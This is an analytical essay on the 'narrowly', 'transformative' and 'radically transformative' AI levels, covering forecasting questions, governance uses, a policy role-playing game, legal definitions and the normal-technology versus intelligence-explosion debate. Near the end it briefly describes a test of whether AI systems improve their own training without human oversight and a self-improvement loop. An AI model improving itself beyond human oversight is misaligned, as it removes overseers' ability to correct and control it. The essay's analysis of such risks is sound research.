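No statistical office gives technologies a Richter score. When a LEAP question has no outside data to settle it, the organisers generally ask the panelists, on the resolution date, for their best estimate of the true value. This provides a way to settle the question, but it means panelists are partly forecasting one another's opinions. They may also interpret "net impact" differently. If AI cured many diseases and caused a terrible war, some might subtract one effect from the other, while others might add them together.

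Panel judgments are also easy to misreport. Another LEAP question described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress and asked what *share* of panelists would choose each as the best description of 2030. The first version of the paper presented the average answer for rapid progress as a 23% *chance* that the world would look that way. In a comment on *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the project's announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader objected that panelists had not been asked for that probability, and the Forecasting Research Institute corrected the text. The two can differ greatly, since someone certain that exactly 23% of panelists would choose "rapid" would give no chance that most of them would.

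Forecasters can discover their errors much sooner when questions have precise criteria. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best model to score 14% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems, in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, so the experts learned within months that they had been too cautious about this test. They will have to wait until 2040 to learn whether they were also too cautious about AI's effects on society, and even then they may disagree.

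### One resolvable question for each level

Making a forecasting question resolvable usually means making it narrower. Sarma and colleagues think this probably makes the dates on prediction platforms too early, since a narrower target is easier to meet. For example, Longterm Wiki quotes the criteria for a question about general AI on the forecasting site Metaculus, which include passing a demanding conversation test and assembling a model Ferrari from instructions. Both are fairly easy to check, but a machine could do them without changing any workplace.

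The three questions below accept a similar loss. The thresholds are illustrative.

| Level | Question | Who settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Will at least five states have used weapons that select and attack targets without human approval in every year from 2031 to 2035? | An arms-research institute chosen in advance |
| Middle | Will output per hour in American businesses outside farming grow by an average of at least 2.5% a year over 2031–35, and faster than in 2007–19 in at least two-thirds of major industries? | The Bureau of Labor Statistics, from figures published by the end of 2037 |
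| Radical | Will the world economy grow by an average of at least 10% a year over 2046–50? | The World Bank |

The narrow question tests for five years of continuous use instead of irreversibility. States might use a weapon for five years and then agree to ban it, so a "yes" would not prove that the change was permanent. The question also covers only warfare, so the answer would be "no" if AI permanently changed schools but not warfare, even though that AI would be narrowly transformative. Asking the same kind of question about ten different domains would help with this second problem. The answer may also be hard to determine, because armies may not disclose whether a human approved a strike.

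The question for the middle level tests for the productivity bonus and, roughly, for breadth, but it doesn't require AI to be the cause. American productivity grew by nearly 3% a year in the decade after 1995, largely because of computing, and about as fast in the 1950s and 1960s. The question could therefore resolve "yes" for reasons unrelated to AI, or "no" because AI's benefits came a few years late. Effects on politics, on family life and in other countries don't count.

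The question about radically transformative AI sets a threshold of 10% annual growth in the world economy, far above the 2% or so that the industrial revolution brought. Lowering the threshold to 2% would be pointless, because the world economy normally grows faster than that now. It makes more sense to compare growth with what came before. British income per head grew by 1.1% a year between 1830 and 1860, just under three times its average over the previous fifty years. Three times today's world growth would be about 9%, so 10% is defensible. But the answer would be "no" if AI wrecked the world economy, even though that would also be a radical change.

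The stand-ins also don't preserve the nesting of the levels, in which radically transformative AI also counts as transformative. World growth could exceed 10% because of Asia while American productivity stayed ordinary, so the answer would be "yes" to the radical question and "no" to the middle one. To keep the consistency check, forecasters would have to use one measure for both levels, with a higher threshold for the radical one.

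A forecaster could preserve more of the original meaning by asking whether, in 2040, two-thirds of a panel appointed in advance will say that AI has brought change matching the definition of a given level. Panelists could consider how permanent and broad the change is and how much of it is due to AI, none of which a growth figure shows. They would also bring their own views on how hard a change must be to undo, so the forecast would depend on who was on the panel. Asking about both growth and the panel's judgment seems better than choosing one. If the panel said in 2040 that AI had reached the middle level while productivity growth was still ordinary, its members would at least have to explain what they had seen that the statistics didn't show.

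## Do the levels help people who work on AI governance?

The levels are most useful for giving governance researchers a name for a size of change they used to overlook, between the harms of today's software and the arrival of machines that match humans. They are much less useful for warning that more radical change is coming. Most writers who borrowed the terms have also dropped the distinctions between them.

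### The case for a middle level

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone argued that researchers were neglecting AI that could change all of society without matching human abilities. They worried partly about speed. When earlier general purpose technologies replaced workers, entrepreneurs found new uses for the labour. AI works with computers and networks that firms already own, so it could bring change on electricity's scale much faster than electricity did, and entrepreneurs might not keep up.

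A government that worries only about superintelligence might fund research on controlling it, while one that worries only about present harms might audit hiring software for bias. Either might fail to plan for a tenth of office workers needing new occupations within five years (an illustrative figure), which AI well short of human level could cause.

*The future of AI*, a set of scenarios from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, describes how much trouble AI could cause without reaching general intelligence. In its "Plateau" scenario, progress stalls before that point, and there are two possible endings. In one, AI becomes an ordinary and widely available tool. In the other, hackers strip the safeguards from a model that anyone can download, ransomware overwhelms shops and town governments, and the European Union turns its cybersecurity agency into a police force with emergency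 powers. The scenarios are fictional and don't show how likely either ending is. But a government that had planned only for superintelligence would be poorly prepared for the second.

The claim that researchers neglected such cases rested mainly on the judgment of people in the field. The 2021 draft cites earlier work by one of its own authors to support it. The claim was probably fair at the time, but it is weaker now because economists have since modelled AI's effects at several sizes, the LEAP panel forecasts the chance that AI will match electricity's impact, and statistical agencies track adoption every few weeks. This added research does not mean that governments have prepared any better.

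Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone also made practical suggestions that don't depend on there being exactly three levels. They wanted the main AI conferences to host discussions of AI's longer-lasting effects, and funders to support projects that join AI researchers with social scientists and policy experts. In 2020 NeurIPS, the field's leading conference, began requiring authors to discuss the broader impacts of their papers. They thought this was a good start but wanted researchers to also consider whole lines of research and how hard their effects would be to reverse.

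### Near-term and long-term concerns

The gap in the middle came partly from a split among researchers. In *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, Baum (2018) described "presentists", who want attention on AI that exists or soon will, and "futurists", who care more about advanced AI that may be far off, and proposed to reconcile them through their shared interest in AI. In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) argued that it is a mistake to treat the two sets of issues as disconnected, and that researchers on each side have good reasons to take the other's concerns seriously.

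Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, objected to the labels "near-term" and "long-term". They found that writers used them for four different things, each a matter of degree. The last column of the table compares these four things with the three-level scheme.

| What varies | "Near-term" end | "Long-term" end | Do the three levels grade it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Current AI | Much more advanced AI | No |
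| Impacts | Immediate effects | Effects far in the future | Only in part: the change must last, but it can start at any time |
| Certainty | Well-understood problems | Speculative problems | No |
| Extremity | Effects of any size | Especially large effects | Yes |

Confusing these can produce arguments in which neither side addresses the other's point. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni argued against Bostrom's warnings about superintelligence by citing a survey in which experts did not expect it soon, but Bostrom's argument did not depend on it arriving soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the two really disagreed about how important and tractable the problem is today.

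As the table shows, the levels can also help researchers who study current AI but are interested in its effects decades from now. Prunkl and Whittlestone put most of their own work in this category because others had neglected it. The narrow and middle levels let such researchers describe how large the lasting effect might be. However, Whittlestone co-wrote both papers, so they are not independent evidence that the middle was neglected.

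The four dimensions seem more useful than the levels for describing a research project. A funder learns more from "lasting effects of current face-recognition systems" than from "narrowly transformative AI", which could equally mean drone swarms ten years from now. The levels are better for comparing the size of the changes studied in different projects.

Bias is a harder problem for anyone who wants the levels to unite the two camps. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone exclude biased software from their scheme in a footnote because they think it lacks the potential for practically irreversible change. A year earlier, Prunkl and Whittlestone had asked how injustices from current algorithms could have "very long-lasting and irreversible consequences for inequality". This was a question, so the two papers don't strictly contradict each other. But algorithmic bias is one of the main subjects of near-term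 research, and people who study it are unlikely to adopt a scale that excludes it.

The camps may not need a shared scale. *Bridging the gap*, a paper on the same divide, borrows the legal idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people support the same decision for different reasons. One group might want independent tests of AI models because it fears discrimination, and another because it fears loss of control. Both could support the same rule without agreeing on how large AI's effects will be.

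#### Would sceptics join in?

Another reason Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone separated the middle level from the radical one is that many people think radical change from AI is centuries away or impossible, and may refuse to discuss it. A change on the scale of electricity is easier to take seriously, and it could still have severe effects.

Andrew Ng is a good example of the sceptics the levels were meant to reach. Prunkl and Whittlestone quote him comparing worry about advanced AI to worry about overpopulation on Mars, since nobody can work productively on the problem yet. But he has also compared AI's future impact to that of electricity. Someone with both views could willingly discuss the middle level, transformative AI, but not superintelligence.

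But some sceptics reject the middle level too. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, for example, doubts that AI will match even electricity. The name "transformative AI" probably also puts some sceptics off. Those who know the term from Karnofsky, or from economists who use it for the end of human labour, will assume they are being asked to discuss exactly what they consider far-fetched.

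### Do lower levels give warning of higher ones?

If radical change always came after a smaller change, governments could treat a change on the scale of electricity as a warning. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone left open whether this order always holds, and there are historical examples on both sides.

Domesticated plants and steam power support the idea that small changes grow into large ones. Each seems to have driven a production revolution, at least at first, though historians dispute how much of the industrial revolution to credit to steam. Steam engines pumped water out of mines long before they ran railways, but this early use gave little warning of the larger change, because British growth in 1800 still looked much as it had before.

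A narrow transformation does not always lead to a broader one. Nuclear weapons irreversibly changed warfare, but no broader transformation followed, at least not directly. Anyone in 1950 who took them as a sign that physics would soon transform ordinary life would have been mostly wrong. Under the scheme, electricity and the combustion engine also fall short of the radically transformative level.

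Such false alarms may be common. Under the scheme, two of the twenty-four general purpose technologies that Lipsey and his co-authors listed, plant domestication and the steam engine, started a production revolution. That is about 8% if all twenty-four reached the middle level. The figure may not apply directly to AI, because few earlier technologies could help invent their own successors. But it suggests that reaching the middle level would, by itself, be modest evidence that a production revolution would follow.

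The opposite failure, in which the radical level arrives without the middle one, would be worse. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone called this a "radical shift" in their 2019 draft. By 2021 they attributed it to a discontinuous jump in technical progress, after which no lower-level effects would have served as warning signs. They gave no historical example, and neither production revolution seems to be one. Such a shift is possible for AI mainly because developers could improve a system greatly before many people had used it.

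Each order of events calls for different preparation:

| Order of events | Closest precedent | What governments would need |
|---|---|---|
| A lower level, and nothing further | Nuclear weapons, electricity | Rules and institutions for that change, without much spending on larger ones |
| A lower level, then a higher one decades later | Steam | Time to learn from the smaller change and adapt the same institutions |
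| A lower level, then a higher one within a few years | None that is clear | Plans and agreements ready before the smaller change is complete |
| The radical level directly | None that is clear | Safety research and international agreements based on forecasts and tests of AI systems |

A government can't know in advance which level of change AI will bring, so Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone recommended preparing for several. Better unemployment insurance, built for a change on the scale of electricity, would still be useful if something larger followed. Work on controlling superhuman systems would be of little use if AI stopped at electricity's level, but nobody could do it quickly after a jump to a higher level.

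The levels apply to each AI technology separately, which further limits the warning. If drones permanently changed warfare, that would be little evidence of whether language models were about to transform science. Only a smaller change from the same technology, or from one that shares its methods, would resemble the case of steam.

The levels describe AI's effects on society, which lag behind what AI systems can do. A firm might develop an AI that could do most scientific work while productivity figures still looked ordinary. At least until the firm released the system, tests of it would give earlier warning than its level. The levels could still help officials judge what the test results would mean for society if firms and governments used the system widely.

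### Radically transformative AI as a game piece

Intelligence Rising, Gruetzemacher's role-playing game, is the most sustained use of the levels so far. Between September 2020 and July 2024, three facilitators ran 43 games lasting almost 200 hours in total. In the typical version Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe, two teams play governments and two play technology companies. Each turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions and divides its research effort between projects, without knowing what the other teams have chosen. It can keep its policy actions or its research choices secret.

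Research in the game follows a technology tree with two branches, one for AI that models language and the world and one for reinforcement learning. The tree has four levels, which grade capabilities and are separate from the scheme's three levels. At the fourth, a team can build radically transformative AI. A team therefore reaches the "radical" stage by finishing a research project, before the system has had any effect on the game's society. Other teams may finish in the same turn, and a dice roll helps determine whether each system is safe.

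This makes sense for a game, which needs a clear moment when somebody has won the race. But it turns a term for impact into a label for capability. The original article left open whether human-level AI would match the industrial revolution by itself, and players can't test this because the rules assume that the most advanced AI has the potential for radical change.

The facilitators' most relevant finding is that AI can be dramatically destabilising before anyone develops radically transformative AI. Governments in the games were usually slow, and their policies were more reactive than proactive. When they acted strongly on safety early, they sometimes turned to other issues in later turns. Disruption before radically transformative AI was therefore not a reliable warning, because players often dealt with the latest problem without preparing for the next. The facilitators suspect that real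 governments might also become complacent after acting once, and might pay attention again only after a serious accident.

If this is right, the neglected-middle argument needs a small change. Lower-level effects would matter even if they gave no warning, because they could damage the trust and institutions that governments would need later. The facilitators thought the best outcomes required early recognition of the problem, years of building trust, and international agreements with strong verification. Governments that had spent those years in crisis would find all three harder.

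However, the evidence is weak. The game's designers wrote the rules so that companies would race ahead and create problems for governments unless governments acted first, so some of the instability was assumed from the start. Three people helped design the game, ran it, supplied the reflections and co-wrote the paper, though a fourth author, who had not run any games, led the discussion in which they gave their views. They had filled in records for only 17 of the 43 games. At least 39 games included players with expert knowledge of AI or its governance, which made the moves more realistic but probably left the players more worried than real officials would be.

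The games are most useful as a source of ideas about what could go wrong, but they can't show how often it would. The authors acknowledge most of these limitations, and their conclusion that instability could come early is plausible even without the games. That conclusion would be stronger if the same pattern appeared under rules that let AI progress cause fewer problems, or with players who had no prior interest in AI risk.

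### Who else has adopted the terms?

Outside the game, writers have mostly taken one idea from the scheme without its levels. The clearest example is METR's *AGI*, a short guide to definitions from an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. It describes transformative AI as a related concept that "emphasizes societal change comparable to the industrial revolution" and cites Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's 2019 draft. But that draft reserved the industrial revolution benchmark for *radically* transformative AI and proposed a lower benchmark, electricity, for plain "transformative AI".

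The mistake is understandable, since the draft also discusses Karnofsky's definition, which does use that benchmark. It doesn't affect the rest of METR's guide, which uses "AGI" for AI that automates the vast majority of non-physical work at an expert level. But a reader who trusted the footnote would think the draft adopts the usage it was written to change.

Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar whom Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone thank for comments, kept more of the scheme. His definition in *Components of strategic clarity* combines the scheme's central criterion, practical irreversibility, with the industrial-revolution benchmark, but does not divide the term into levels. Convergence Analysis similarly mixed the scheme's wording with that benchmark.

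AISafety.info's *What are the differences between AGI, transformative AI, and superintelligence?*, an introduction for newcomers, goes back to defining AI by ability, describing all three terms as attempts to define "AI capability milestones". A newcomer who learned the term "transformative AI" there would have no reason to ask how many parts of life a system affects, or whether the effects could be undone.

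These few cases can't establish how most of the field uses the terms, but they are consistent with each other. Irreversibility was a new idea that writers could add to whatever definition they already preferred. Adopting the levels meant using a familiar term for a smaller change than Karnofsky had meant, and writers seem to have had little reason to do that.

### Could a law use the levels?

Policymakers have so far built major initiatives around other terms. According to Maas's 2023 review for the Institute for Law & AI, "general-purpose AI" is a central category in the European Union's AI Act, and "frontier AI models" were the focus of the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain. Both terms describe kinds of systems, so an official can at least begin applying them by examining a product.

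Maas separates three reasons for defining AI: to build it, to study its effects on society, and to regulate it. The levels were clearly meant for studying effects. Maas reports the legal scholar Jonas Schuett's tests for legal definitions, which should cover neither too much nor too little and be precise, understandable, practicable and flexible. Others would add that a developer should be able to tell before release whether a law applies.

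The levels are flexible because they don't mention any particular technology, so they would not go out of date when engineers changed their methods. Their historical examples also make them fairly easy to understand. They do badly on the other criteria, mainly because of the word "potential". A judge could read it to cover almost every general system or almost none, and a developer couldn't run a test before release to see which reading applied.

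Many courts give a legal term its ordinary meaning unless the law defines it, and in ordinary business language "transformative AI" can mean a better customer-service system. A statute that used the phrase without defining it might therefore apply to far more companies than legislators intended.

Precise terms can also fail. In the 1990s, American export controls defined "high-performance computers" by a fixed number of operations per second, and officials had to update the threshold six times within a decade because ordinary computers kept passing it. Maas calls such cases "governance misspecification", in which the thing a law names stops matching the problem the law was meant to solve.

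This suggests a more modest use for the levels. Lawmakers could define the systems they regulate by capability or computing power, then use the levels in regular reviews of whether those thresholds still covered the AI they were worried about. Reviewers might ask whether any system below the threshold was causing change that would be hard to undo, and whether that change was spreading beyond one sector. They could give a reasoned answer without having to prove it in court. The narrow level would be particularly useful because a small, specialised surveillance system could cause lasting change without coming near a threshold designed for general models.

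### Normal technology or an intelligence explosion?

One way to test the levels is to see whether they clarify an actual dispute. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is "normal" in the way that electricity and the internet were. They expect its effects to be large but to take decades, because people and organisations need time to adapt. Their opponents expect an intelligence explosion, in which AI becomes good enough at AI research to build better AI, which builds better AI still.

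The levels correct a misunderstanding about people who compare AI to electricity, which is the scheme's model for the middle level. Narayanan and Kapoor make this comparison, so they are not denying that AI could be transformative in the scheme's sense. On this they disagree with the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, and a journalist who called all of them "AI sceptics" would miss the difference.

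*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) divides the debate over whether AGI will transform society into "transformationalists" and "skeptics", with strong and weak versions of each. A strong transformationalist thinks the transformation is inevitable, and a weak one thinks it is likely. The levels can describe the view of someone who is confident that AI will match the impact of electricity and equally confident that it will not bring a new industrial revolution. Fisher and Severini's categories have no obvious place for that view, because the strong and weak versions differ in confidence, not in the size of the transformation.

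However, Fisher and Severini's analysis also shows why the levels can't do much more to resolve the dispute. Fisher and Severini trace the disagreement to three questions that aren't about the size of a change: whether intelligence can exist outside biology, over what period people should make predictions, and what path technology follows over the long run.

#### Is it about speed?

Timing is part of the dispute, but the definitions of the levels don't include it. Electricity made American output nearly a fifth larger over thirty years. If AI produced the same total gain in five years, it would add over three percentage points of growth a year, about six times electricity's annual contribution. Workers would have one parliamentary term to adapt instead of a generation.

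It is unclear whether the faster change belongs at a higher level, because Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone define extremity as the size of a change "relative to the time period". If that means relative to what is normal for the era, both cases could belong to the middle level. If it means the size of the change divided by how long it takes, the five-year version is much more extreme and might approach the radical level. On the second reading, two people could disagree about AI's level only because they disagreed about its speed.

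The dispute can't be only about speed either. If both sides agreed that a large change would take fifteen years, they would still give different reasons and probably still want different policies.

#### The loop

The deepest disagreement is about mechanism. According to Fisher and Severini, the writer and computer scientist Vernor Vinge based his 1993 argument for a coming "singularity" on technology that keeps accelerating, an explosion of intelligence, and people's desire to get ahead of their competitors. The inventor Ray Kurzweil concedes that any single technology levels off, but argues that each successor improves faster, so progress as a whole keeps accelerating. Bostrom is more cautious, making the outcome depend on current trends continuing and on superintelligence being possible, though he thinks both likely.

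Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the limits come after invention, because better AI methods still have to become useful products, and people then have to adopt those products and reorganise their work around them. Faster invention doesn't necessarily shorten those steps. Someone who believed in the feedback loop could reply that sufficiently capable AI would also speed up adoption, or could have political and military effects before most firms adopt it.

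Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, offers tests that come closer to this disagreement than a level does. He proposes five ways to tell whether AI is still developing like earlier technologies or has broken with them:

- whether simple trends still predict how well new models perform;
- whether AI systems materially improve their own training, evaluation or deployment without human oversight;
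- whether audits and incident reports still reduce harm, or harm grows faster than oversight;
- whether computing power, energy and data still limit progress;
- whether labour markets, schools and the law adapt within years, or are overwhelmed within months.

The self-improvement test addresses the loop directly, and the adaptation test addresses speed. But the word "materially" leaves room for argument, and humans could supervise a very fast loop, so oversight would not rule out an explosion. Trends could also keep predicting performance accurately even as it rose fast enough to overwhelm governments. Still, both sides could examine the same laboratory and learn something about who was right, years before they could agree on AI's level.

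Makrehchi also thinks three historical comparisons apply to AI at once. He compares its risks with those of nuclear weapons and its effects on work with those of the industrial revolution, and he sees it as a continuation of the computing revolutions of the past fifty years. Combining comparisons fits the dispute better than placing AI on a single scale. AI's typical uses could spread as slowly as Narayanan and Kapoor expect while a few systems posed risks that seem remote on their account. The three-level scheme gives each technology a single level, which would hide that combination unless a forecaster gave separate probabilities for the ordinary and extreme cases.

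| | Normal technology | Intelligence explosion | Do the levels show the difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the change | Comparable to electricity or the internet | At least comparable to the industrial revolution | Yes |
| Speed | Decades | Years or less once the loop starts | Only if the forecaster adds dates |
| Mechanism | People and organisations gradually adopt useful products | AI repeatedly improves AI | No |
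| Main policy | Make society more resilient and correct problems as they appear | Secure and control the most capable systems in advance | Only partly |

The policies in the last row depend more on what sets the pace of change than on the level. If adoption sets the pace, governments can correct many mistakes as they go, even when the eventual change is very large. But if AI's improvement of itself sets the pace, they may have to act while AI's measured effects are still only narrowly transformative. An adviser who wants to understand the two sides should therefore ask each which level it expects, when it expects it, and what could stop AI from improving itself, and give the most weight to the last answer.
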